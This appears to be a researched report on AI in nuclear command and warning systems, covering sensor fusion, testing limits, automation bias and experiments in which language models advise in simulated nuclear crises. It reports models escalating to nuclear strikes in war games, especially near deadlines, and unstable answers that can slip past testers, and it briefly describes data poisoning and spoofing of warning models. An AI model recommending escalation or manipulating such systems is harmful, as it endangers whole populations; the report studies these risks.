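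Neither Cotton's remarks nor the statement specifies whether the tools would use language models. One known link between such models and the nuclear weapons establishment is that the US national laboratories use OpenAI's models, according to Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). She lists this under managing and securing the stockpile, which is a different task from advising a president.

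AI could also help with adaptive targeting, planners' term for changing the list of targets as new intelligence comes in. Software would combine the latest data, estimate which targets matter most and recommend a new order of priority. The appeal is greatest for mobile targets, because their locations change, unlike those of silos. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with its nuclear policy specialist Sylvia Mishra, describes this as a potential use of AI, not a current one. Mishra expects AI to be used most in warning, decision support and targeting, and expects the risks to be greatest there too.

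### Sending the order

Major General Ty Neuman, who was responsible for planning at the Air Force command that runs its bombers and ICBMs, proposed using AI to choose the route for sending orders after the president has decided. At the discussion that Trevithick covered, he said that future orders would have many possible routes, some of which an enemy might have compromised. He said a human operator could not work out which was fastest and safest, so AI would have to.

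A routing tool should not be able to cause an unauthorised launch, because crews would still check the codes in the message. The worst it could do is delay or lose an order, including an order to stop. Neuman also wanted a person in the loop to check the data, since the output of AI is only as good as its input. It's not obvious how that would work if, as he had argued, no person can judge the routes in time.

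There is no public evidence that agents do any of these jobs in nuclear command. In the closest case, the Air Force has ordered AI agents for the new E-4C command aircraft but has not disclosed their purpose. Shanahan thinks military use of agents is highly likely, and warns that enforcing prohibitions on an agent will be far harder than directing it towards a particular task.

### Russia, China and other countries

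Much less is known about countries other than the United States. Saalman's survey of the United States, China and India found that the United States publishes by far the most on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. For China and India, she had to rely heavily on technical journals, news reports and industry sources.

China has several projects that might involve AI in the warning stage. Saalman lists radars, early-warning aircraft and other platforms among the equipment thought to use it for situational awareness. She is more tentative about the command system itself, writing that AI "would ostensibly enhance" the ability of China's missile force to sift data and pass on timely analysis. Researchers at Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries do not trust each other, and a scholar at Dalian Maritime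 University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable. Others in China worry that AI will weaken deterrence or lead to mistaken use. These arguments about what AI might do are poor evidence of what the Chinese military has installed.

India's official documents give even less detail. In 2018, a defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare as an area for AI, but gave no specifics. Saalman found signs that India uses AI to manufacture its Agni and Prithvi missiles, a use far removed from launch decisions.

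There is little to add to Ryabikhin's account of Russia. The automatic warning software he described does not require machine learning, and the claim he repeated about AI in Perimeter remains unconfirmed. There is too little public evidence to judge the role of AI in the nuclear command systems of Britain, France, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

### Is AI already part of nuclear command?

In July 2025, Mishra told the Institute for Security and Technology that AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) was "not a novel concept", and that sensors and early-warning components already used it to identify and track threats. In September, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal nuclear decision procedures.

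Mishra and Reiner disagree with Shanahan less than it appears. They count rule-based warning software as AI, so by their definition NC3 has contained AI for decades. Shanahan is mainly concerned with newer systems that learn or behave unpredictably. Mishra also includes the sensors that feed NC3, whereas Shanahan puts intelligence and surveillance sensors in a separate category of "adjacent" systems, where he considers the integration of AI "all but certain".

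| Is AI part of American NC3? | Counting the warning sensors and their software | Counting only the president's decision and the order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software counts as AI | Yes, for decades | Perhaps, depending on how simple a rule counts |
| Only machine learning counts as AI | Probably, if SciTec's account of FORGE is right | No public evidence that it is |

The narrower definition of AI is more useful for judging new risks, because engineers have long experience of testing rule-based software. But the broader definition of NC3 seems better, because missile-warning satellites exist largely to inform a nuclear decision and US doctrine treats monitoring as a function of nuclear command. Under these definitions, machine learning has probably entered the American system at its first stage. Shanahan could hardly have taken account of FORGE's new software, however, because the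 Space Force accepted it in the same month that his article appeared.

Shanahan's "no evidence" is too strong as a statement about what American commanders wanted, though he may have meant that no country had announced a specific plan. Strategic Command had told Congress six months earlier that it wanted to adopt machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture, and Neuman had said that AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3. Shanahan himself quotes Cotton's promise to use AI to speed up decisions.

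In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This fits the public record, in which the nuclear proposals are mostly remarks by generals, while the programmes with contracts deal with missile warning. But the low priority gives only limited protection, because analysts and planners who use AI every day for conventional war will probably keep using it when a crisis turns nuclear, and their assessments will reach the president whether or not anyone has approved AI for nuclear command.

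## How AI can strengthen or weaken the checks on a false warning

Most of the known false alarms ended because a second source contradicted the first and someone doubted the warning and had time to check it. This safeguard depends on four assumptions: separate sensors fail independently, engineers can find faults by testing, the people on duty judge for themselves, and leaders use any time they gain to deliberate. AI decision aids could undermine or support each of these, and sometimes the same feature could do both.

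### Sensors that share a model

Dual phenomenology gives less protection if one AI model reads both the satellite and radar feeds and issues a single assessment, because a fault in the model then affects the reading of both.

Even a model without faults can make the sensors less independent. Fusing two feeds is useful because one can change how the software interprets the other. After an infrared detection, for example, a faint radar echo is more likely to be a missile. The model may therefore report that both sensors have detected an attack, even though an operator looking only at the radar would have dismissed the echo. Using separate models doesn't guarantee independence either. If engineers train an infrared classifier and a radar classifier on the same simulated attacks, a mistake in the simulation could cause errors in both.

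It takes very little sharing to do damage. In the earlier illustrative example, each sensor gave a false alarm in 1 ten-minute window out of 10,000, and two independent sensors gave one together in 1 window out of 100 million. Now suppose that one model fuses both feeds, and that 1% of false alarms appear on both sensors as a result. Shared false alarms then occur in 0.01 × 0.0001 of all windows, or 1 in a million, which is a hundred times the rate of coincidences. Adding the two rates and applying Bayes' rule to a peacetime warning gives

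(0.00000001 × 0.98) / (0.00000001 × 0.98 + 0.00000101) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

| Share of false alarms common to both sensors | Chance that a double warning is real in peacetime | Chance that it is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 91% |
| All | 0.01% | 50% |

The second sensor adds no information in the bottom row. Even in the crisis column, which looks more reassuring, the chance that the warning is false rises from 1 in 10,000 in the first row to 1 in 100 in the 1% row. Operators would see the same two alarms in every case, so an officer who believes that the sensors are independent will rely on the top row's figures even if another row is correct.

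The 1% figure is invented, and there appears to be no public measurement of how often fused warning systems make shared errors. The worry is based on reasoning and on past failures of simpler equipment, such as the faulty chip of 1980. Shanahan expects that errors from a flawed or manipulated model could spread through connected systems, and that small errors could have disproportionate effects once several models feed into each other.

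*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise in which AI researchers and policy specialists played national security advisers in a crisis between fictional countries. Players worried that an enemy had tampered with their data, especially when policymakers depended on a single system that combined several feeds. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted but were not sure this was technically possible.

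Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, make a good case for using AI to combine sensor feeds with other intelligence. They think AI could do this faster than people can, and could tell missiles from decoys or unusual natural events. It might even distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. That would help when a launch is real but its purpose is unclear, because a second sensor can't resolve the purpose. But they offer no test results for this ability, and some missiles can carry either kind of warhead.

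They also suggest that software could recognise error patterns that reveal a faulty sensor, which would directly address common-cause failure. If such a program caught 90% of the shared false alarms and passed on every warning of a real attack, a peacetime double warning would move from the 1% row of the table to the 0.1% row, where it has an 8% chance of being real. Engineers would have to build the program separately from the fusion model, or the same fault could cause errors in both.

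Another use that Hruby and Miller describe seems more dangerous. If intelligence had already shown launch preparations at a site, an infrared detection there could trigger a warning before any radar had picked up a missile. Leaders would start deliberating early and adjust if radar data contradicted the warning. For the first few minutes, this replaces the second sensor with an intelligence judgement that may come from AI.

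One safeguard is to keep giving officers the separate sensor feeds and to treat the AI's fused assessment as one source among several. Direct sensor data exposed the false alarms of 1980 because it did not pass through the broken device. However, larger sensor networks will produce more data than people can process in time, which is one of the main reasons to use AI in warning systems. Officers may therefore be unable to make much use of the raw feeds.

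### What testing can establish

Engineers can often use a mechanical part's design, as well as its test record, to argue that it is reliable. Nobody wrote the rule that a trained model follows, so they have to rely mostly on its test record. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that earlier safety reviews may have assumed that technologies can be adequately tested, and that this assumption may no longer be true.

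A simple piece of statistics shows how hard the problem is. If a system's true error rate is x per trial, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − x)ⁿ. Set this to 0.05, so that a perfect record would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives x ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest likely error rate of a system that made no errors in testing. For example, if a system makes no errors in 300 trials, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 100.

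To match two independent sensors, a fused system would have to give a false warning in fewer than 1 in 100 million ten-minute windows. Demonstrating that would take 300 million windows (3 / 0.00000001) without a false warning, or about 5,700 years of operation at roughly 52,600 windows a year.

| Claim to demonstrate | Error-free windows needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 windows | 30,000 | 7 months |
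| Shared false alarms occur in fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million | 57 years |
| The fused system gives a false warning in fewer than 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5,700 years |

Nobody could have run the 5,700-year test on the older equipment either, but engineers did not need to. They could test each separate sensor for some months and multiply the two error rates, because they had a physical reason to think the errors were independent. Once a model fuses the feeds, they lose that reason and would need the long test. This seems a stronger argument against fusion than any particular fault critics have imagined.

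The rule of three also applies only if the trials resemble what the system will meet in service. Showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of attacks would take only 300 trials, but no country has launched a nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one. Engineers do have data from missile tests, and Hruby and Miller expect them to fill the gaps for newer missiles with simulated data based on physical models of how rockets burn. For hypersonic weapons there is little flight data, and Hruby and Miller do not consider simulated data a substitute for large amounts of real data.

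A model can also fail badly in conditions that its training data did not include. Rule-based software similarly fails in situations for which nobody has written a rule. Sunlight caused a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983, apparently because the designers had not allowed for it. A nuclear war would create many more unfamiliar conditions, including damaged sensors, jamming and air ionised by explosions. Years of reliable service in peacetime would be weak evidence of how the software would perform in those conditions.

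An enemy can also deliberately cause a model to make errors. In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to the training data so that the model learns a mistake, which may stay hidden until the attacker exploits it. In spoofing, an attacker gives a finished model an input that it will misread. Researchers have often done this by changing a picture so slightly that a person can't see the difference. An error rate from random trials is almost useless for predicting how a model will perform under deliberate attack, because the attacker needs only one input that works.

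A missile-warning system should be harder to fool than a picture classifier, because an attacker would have to produce real heat or a real radar echo, or break into the data link. Hruby and Miller still think that an enemy might fool the system to hide a launch, or that a third party might fake a launch as a diversion. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that making AI resistant to such manipulation has historically been very difficult. Players in the exercise also feared that mere doubts about a system's credibility could lead policymakers to distrust it when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

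Inspection cannot easily show whether an AI system will behave harmfully. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons. They know of no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Researchers are studying how neural networks work internally, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts to agree on them.

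Simulation can replace some real trials. A computer can simulate 300 million windows much faster than the 5,700 years they would take in real time. Engineers can launch thousands of simulated missiles, disable the simulated sensors one at a time, and repeat every test after a software update. They can also replay archived recordings. Twenty years of recordings contain about a million windows, so a replay without errors would put the false-alarm rate below about 1 in 350,000, provided that the engineers had not trained the model on the same recordings.

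But a simulation includes only the causes that its designers thought of. If they leave out sunlight on high clouds, it won't appear even in 300 million windows. A simulation also can't reproduce how officers, commanders and dozens of connected systems would behave together. Shanahan believes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole NC3 enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. Retraining also changes the model, so the old version's record is weaker evidence about the new one.

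The best real-world evidence would probably come from running a model in the background alongside the existing system for years and comparing the two. Hruby and Miller recommend learning from less dangerous military uses first. Some players in the exercise were willing to keep AI systems switched on during a crisis to see how well they performed, though not to rely on them. Keeping them on would give engineers data from crises, the periods they know least about. It would work only if the officers handling the crisis couldn't see the output, and that rule might be hard to keep when they were desperate for information.

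### The officer as an independent check

Air-defence crews have shown that people can trust a machine too much or too little. In 2003, two accidents with American Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because of failures in the equipment that automatically tracks aircraft and tells friend from foe. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The crews deferred to the machine partly because established practice in their organisation was to default to the automated settings.

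The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Similarly, during a false warning, an aid that correctly attributes a hot spot to a gas fire is no use if frightened officers ignore it.

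Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change theirs. After hearing from the AI, about 20% of people with the least background in AI switched, compared with 25% of those who knew a little and 16% of those who knew most. People also switched more often in harder rounds and when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. These figures include people who rightly changed a wrong answer, so they measure reliance rather than error.

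The later study by Kahn and colleagues separates the two. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
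| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets made fewer errors. The civilians did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, so they had good reason to accept advice from any source, but the gap in errors remained after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI. However, the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and both groups were answering a questionnaire with nothing at stake.

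The cadets were better at rejecting bad advice but no better at accepting good advice. The bottom row may exaggerate the aversion, however, because people who kept their answer may just have been sure of it.

If officers at a warning centre did as well as the cadets, they would stop about 11 out of every 12 wrong prompts. That would be very useful, but in the sensor example, a second independent sensor removed 9,999 out of every 10,000 false alarms. An officer watching a fused display is therefore a poor replacement for the independence that the fusion took away. Having more officers watch the same display would help less than it seems, because the same convincing error could mislead all of them.

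People could do better or worse than this under real conditions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that participants relied more on the AI when they faced a countdown. It concludes that time pressure appears to make automation bias more severe. But time pressure also seemed to hurt overall performance less when people had AI help, so the aid was useful on average and more harmful when it was wrong.

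The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Going back to the raw radar data to challenge a fused picture would be this kind of extra work.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. This is the most encouraging evidence, because warning officers are experts with an enormous stake in the answer, although none has ever seen a real attack.

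The players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise also trusted human sources more than machines, which suggests that people don't automatically believe what a computer tells them. But this may change with experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Podvig similarly argues that better warning equipment makes leaders more likely to believe its remaining false alarms. Petrov doubted his computer partly because it was new, a reason that would not apply to an officer whose AI had been right for ten years.

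Officers who rely on AI for a long time may also lose the skills they need to disagree with it. Participants at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) feared that people could lose the ability to think critically about the data and then panic if the AI failed. Other participants thought AI might correct some human biases by presenting a more balanced analysis. For instance, an aid could list the harmless explanations for a signal alongside the hostile one. Officers would probably also stay more independent if they made their own assessment before seeing the AI's, though this takes time.

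### AI that leaders do not know about

AI Frontiers argues that leaders are far too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine's advice on nuclear war, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing than elected ones. This is persuasive for an AI that openly recommends a launch, but much less reassuring for software used several steps earlier in the chain, because a president can't discount the software's output without knowing it was used.

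Shanahan's concern about AI outside NC3 is strongest here. An intelligence tool that nobody classes as nuclear could mistake an exercise for preparations to attack, and its finding could reach the president as an ordinary assessment. If that assessment raised the estimated chance of an attack from the peacetime level to the crisis level in the earlier example, an alarm from a single sensor would seem 50% likely to be real instead of 0.01% likely. An audit limited to nuclear command would find no fault, because the warning system would have worked as before.

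Hidden AI can also make sources look independent when they aren't. If an analyst's summary and a satellite assessment both rely on the same model, leaders may think they confirm each other. Enemies could exploit this, and Shanahan expects them to try, using faked audio or video of leaders and disinformation designed to distort the indicators that analysts watch.

He wants officials to map these indirect influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and share the results with senior civilian and military leaders. The map would go out of date quickly as agencies adopted new tools, but it still seems worth making before a crisis, because he doubts there would be time during one to ask how AI had shaped the intelligence.

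### Who gets the minutes that AI saves

If AI cut the warning teams' first assessment from three minutes to one, the president in Blair's timetable would have heard the options by minute 8 instead of minute 10. The deadline for launching all the ICBMs would stay at minute 17, leaving 9 minutes to decide instead of 7.

But the extra two minutes come at the beginning, when the evidence is weakest. Faster software doesn't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, so a president who waits for confirmation at minute 15 still has only two minutes left.

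AI would help more if it sped up confirmation. In Podvig's figures, both kinds of sensor usually detect an attack by minute 10, up to five minutes before Blair's confirmation. If human checking explained the whole gap and software could do the same work instantly, the cautious president would have 17 − 10 = 7 minutes instead of 2. This is the best argument for faster warning, because the extra time would go to a leader who already had evidence from both kinds of sensor.

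But officers may catch mistakes during those five minutes. According to Hruby and Miller, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued in February 2020 that people should supervise missile detection rather than approve each step, to benefit from the machines' speed. That arrangement would give a president more time but remove a human check. The president would then have to check the warning personally or trust that no check was needed.

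Leaders may not use the extra time to deliberate. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that AI analyses would encourage quicker decisions and speed up the conflict. The Nuclear Threat Initiative worries that events could move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up. AI Frontiers points out that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the early days, before advisers had time to talk them through. Leaders could likewise fix on an early alert that radars later contradict.

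Faster AI software probably strengthens or weakens the checks on a false warning depending on procedure. If staff may brief the president only after confirming the warning, faster software gives them more time to check. If they must call as soon as the software raises an alert, the president gets a less reliable warning sooner. There is little direct evidence either way, since nobody has published a test of what presidents do with two extra minutes.

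An adversary's reaction could easily wipe out the time AI saves. A country that sees its rival speeding up may fear that the rival is preparing to strike first, or has connected its warning system directly to its missiles. It might then keep its own forces at higher readiness or move them closer. Sending submarines near the rival's coast can cut the flight time from 27 minutes to 15, a much larger change than the two minutes software might save. AI that could find mobile missiles would add to the pressure, and Hruby and Miller think countries with small arsenals might adopt launch on warning in response, which would leave them less time to check a warning.

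Rivals can also use AI in their weapons. AI Frontiers says that hypersonic gliders use AI-enabled guidance to steer around sensors and defences, and cut the time for a decision to single digits of minutes. The claim about decision time seems too strong for the United States, where the gliders would mainly delay radar confirmation. AI could be part of the remedy. Hruby and Miller think a large network of space sensors would need AI to track such a weapon and predict its target. They also note that Russia would probably see the network as a step towards shooting down its missiles.

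Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' study considered it paramount that AI in nuclear command give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception before doing anything irreversible. Better communications may help more with this than faster warning. Hruby and Miller consider AI that routes messages around damage relatively low-risk and probably stabilising. In the earlier example of a fragile command system, suppose that better routing raised the chance of successful retaliation after waiting from 50% to 60%. The president should then be at least 1 / (1.95 − 0.6), or 74%, sure of an attack before launching, instead of 69%. The improvement is modest, but it does not disadvantage an enemy that has no plan to attack the communication links.

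## What language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

A language model that drafts a president's options can influence the choice without making it. In Blair's timetable, the president hears the options in about a minute, so any option the model left out will probably not come up, and a president short of time may choose the first one listed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives a less extreme example, where US European Command feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack.

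The effect of such advice on people's decisions is uncertain. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people accept some bad advice from machines. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither a chatbot's advice nor another person's changed how much of a possible £97 prize participants chose to give to charity. Most people already have views about charity, though, while a president hearing unfamiliar war plans would depend much more on whoever wrote them.

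### The first experiments, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five language models ran fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 preset actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Most escalated, often in sudden jumps, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. The models rarely chose nuclear weapons, and Fujimoto and Benz note that they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones.

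Tangermann, in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, quotes GPT-4's reasoning from this study: "We have it! Let's use it." The study included a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model a well-behaved assistant, so the remark is a poor guide to how the products a military would buy would behave.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people. National security experts and players simulated by language models faced the same crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just state a decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players'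 backgrounds. Later writers sometimes overstate the study's conclusion by citing it as showing that models are simply more aggressive than experts.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

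In the simulation, one country has more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other has a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides move at the same time. The actions come from a 30-step escalation ladder adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models receive descriptions of the steps but not their scores.

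| Score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, forward deployment, a demonstration explosion, a direct threat |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, starting with one on a military target |
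| 850 and 950 | Threatening major cities, then preparing a strategic strike as a final warning |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres |

The side that chooses the higher action usually gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Any nuclear-level action also carries a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that moves the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knows that the escalation was accidental.

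| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents moved its choices of 725 and 950 up to 1,000. No model made any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any of them took, returning forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of choices. Tangermann reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 study with Rivera, said it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation".

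Opponents seldom backed down after a nuclear-level action, de-escalating 25% of the time. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents the 25% as the response to an enemy's use of nuclear weapons, but most of the 268 actions counted were signals or threats. For actions scored 450 or higher, Payne reports a de-escalation rate of 18% in one place and 14% (4 out of 28) in another.

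### What the 95% figure counts

News reports usually lead with a figure of 95%. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* gives this as the share of games with some tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons. Payne uses 95% for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and also for the share in which at least one side reached 450 or higher, which he calls tactical use. Each corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. The exception in the second case is GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never went beyond signalling.

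A side can reach 450 or higher without using a nuclear weapon, because that range includes two threats, at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games, and nobody in those games went on to use one, then 17 of the 21 games (81%) involved nuclear use. The headline is therefore roughly right, though the true figure may be somewhat lower.

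Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% rather than 95%. This may be the average of the three models' individual rates (86%, 79% and 64%). The two figures would then measure different things, because a game counts towards the 95% even if only one of its two players crosses the threshold.

### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

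| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's games in which it reached 450 or higher | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median highest action | 175 | 900 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude's median highest action | About 850 | About 850 |

When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 kept to mild actions even as it slowly lost territory, but it attacked near the end when there was one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It used a tactical nuclear weapon, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and won.

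This result is the most relevant to launch on warning, because a president who hears that the ICBMs will be destroyed in minutes also faces a deadline for launching them. Developers who tested a model only without a deadline might wrongly conclude that it would be cautious with one.

But the deadline games also had more alarming stories. One prompt included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. In early rounds of one alarming scenario, played with no enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even though, according to the prompt, survival depended on striking first. That supports his interpretation, although he reports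 it only in passing.

The same scenario is the closest in the tournament to a possible false warning, because players receive intelligence that the enemy is about to launch a massive nuclear strike. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. In another, Claude wrote that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on it could cause "the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. These are single games, but they suggest that the choice of model could greatly affect the advice an officer gets about an unconfirmed warning.

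### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead of running games. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. The team's experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

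In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

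These rates look very different from Payne's, partly because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices in total. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or almost half. A low rate per answer can therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis. The rest of the difference presumably comes from how each side reacted to the other and from the rules of the game.

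The models' answers often changed between runs. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The runs differed only in the order of the options and the randomness that language models normally use to write text. A military command could turn the randomness down so that the answers repeated, but this would also hide how close the model was to recommending something else.

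This instability makes dangerous advice hard to find by testing. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five for a certain prompt. A tester who runs the prompt once has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who runs it five times still has a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording did. On average, models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since some countries really do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. But if American analysts used such a model to predict what North Korea would do, and it overestimated North Korea's readiness to use nuclear weapons, they would be quicker to believe a false alarm.

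Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the nuclear rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models. The small effect on GPT-5.2 is some evidence that the deadline or the prospect of losing, rather than the dramatic stories, made that model so much more aggressive in Payne's deadline games.

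### How much carries over to a real crisis

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that escalates further usually gains territory, so conceding nearly always means losing something. A side that gains enough in one turn wins before the enemy can retaliate on the next, whereas a real leader who launched at the deadline would still face retaliation. These rules probably explain part of why the models used nuclear weapons at the last minute and never conceded.

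League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation in a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that objectives cause escalation more than anything built into the models, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

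If they are right, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the user of a decision aid would always give it an objective, as the president does in General Cotton's example.

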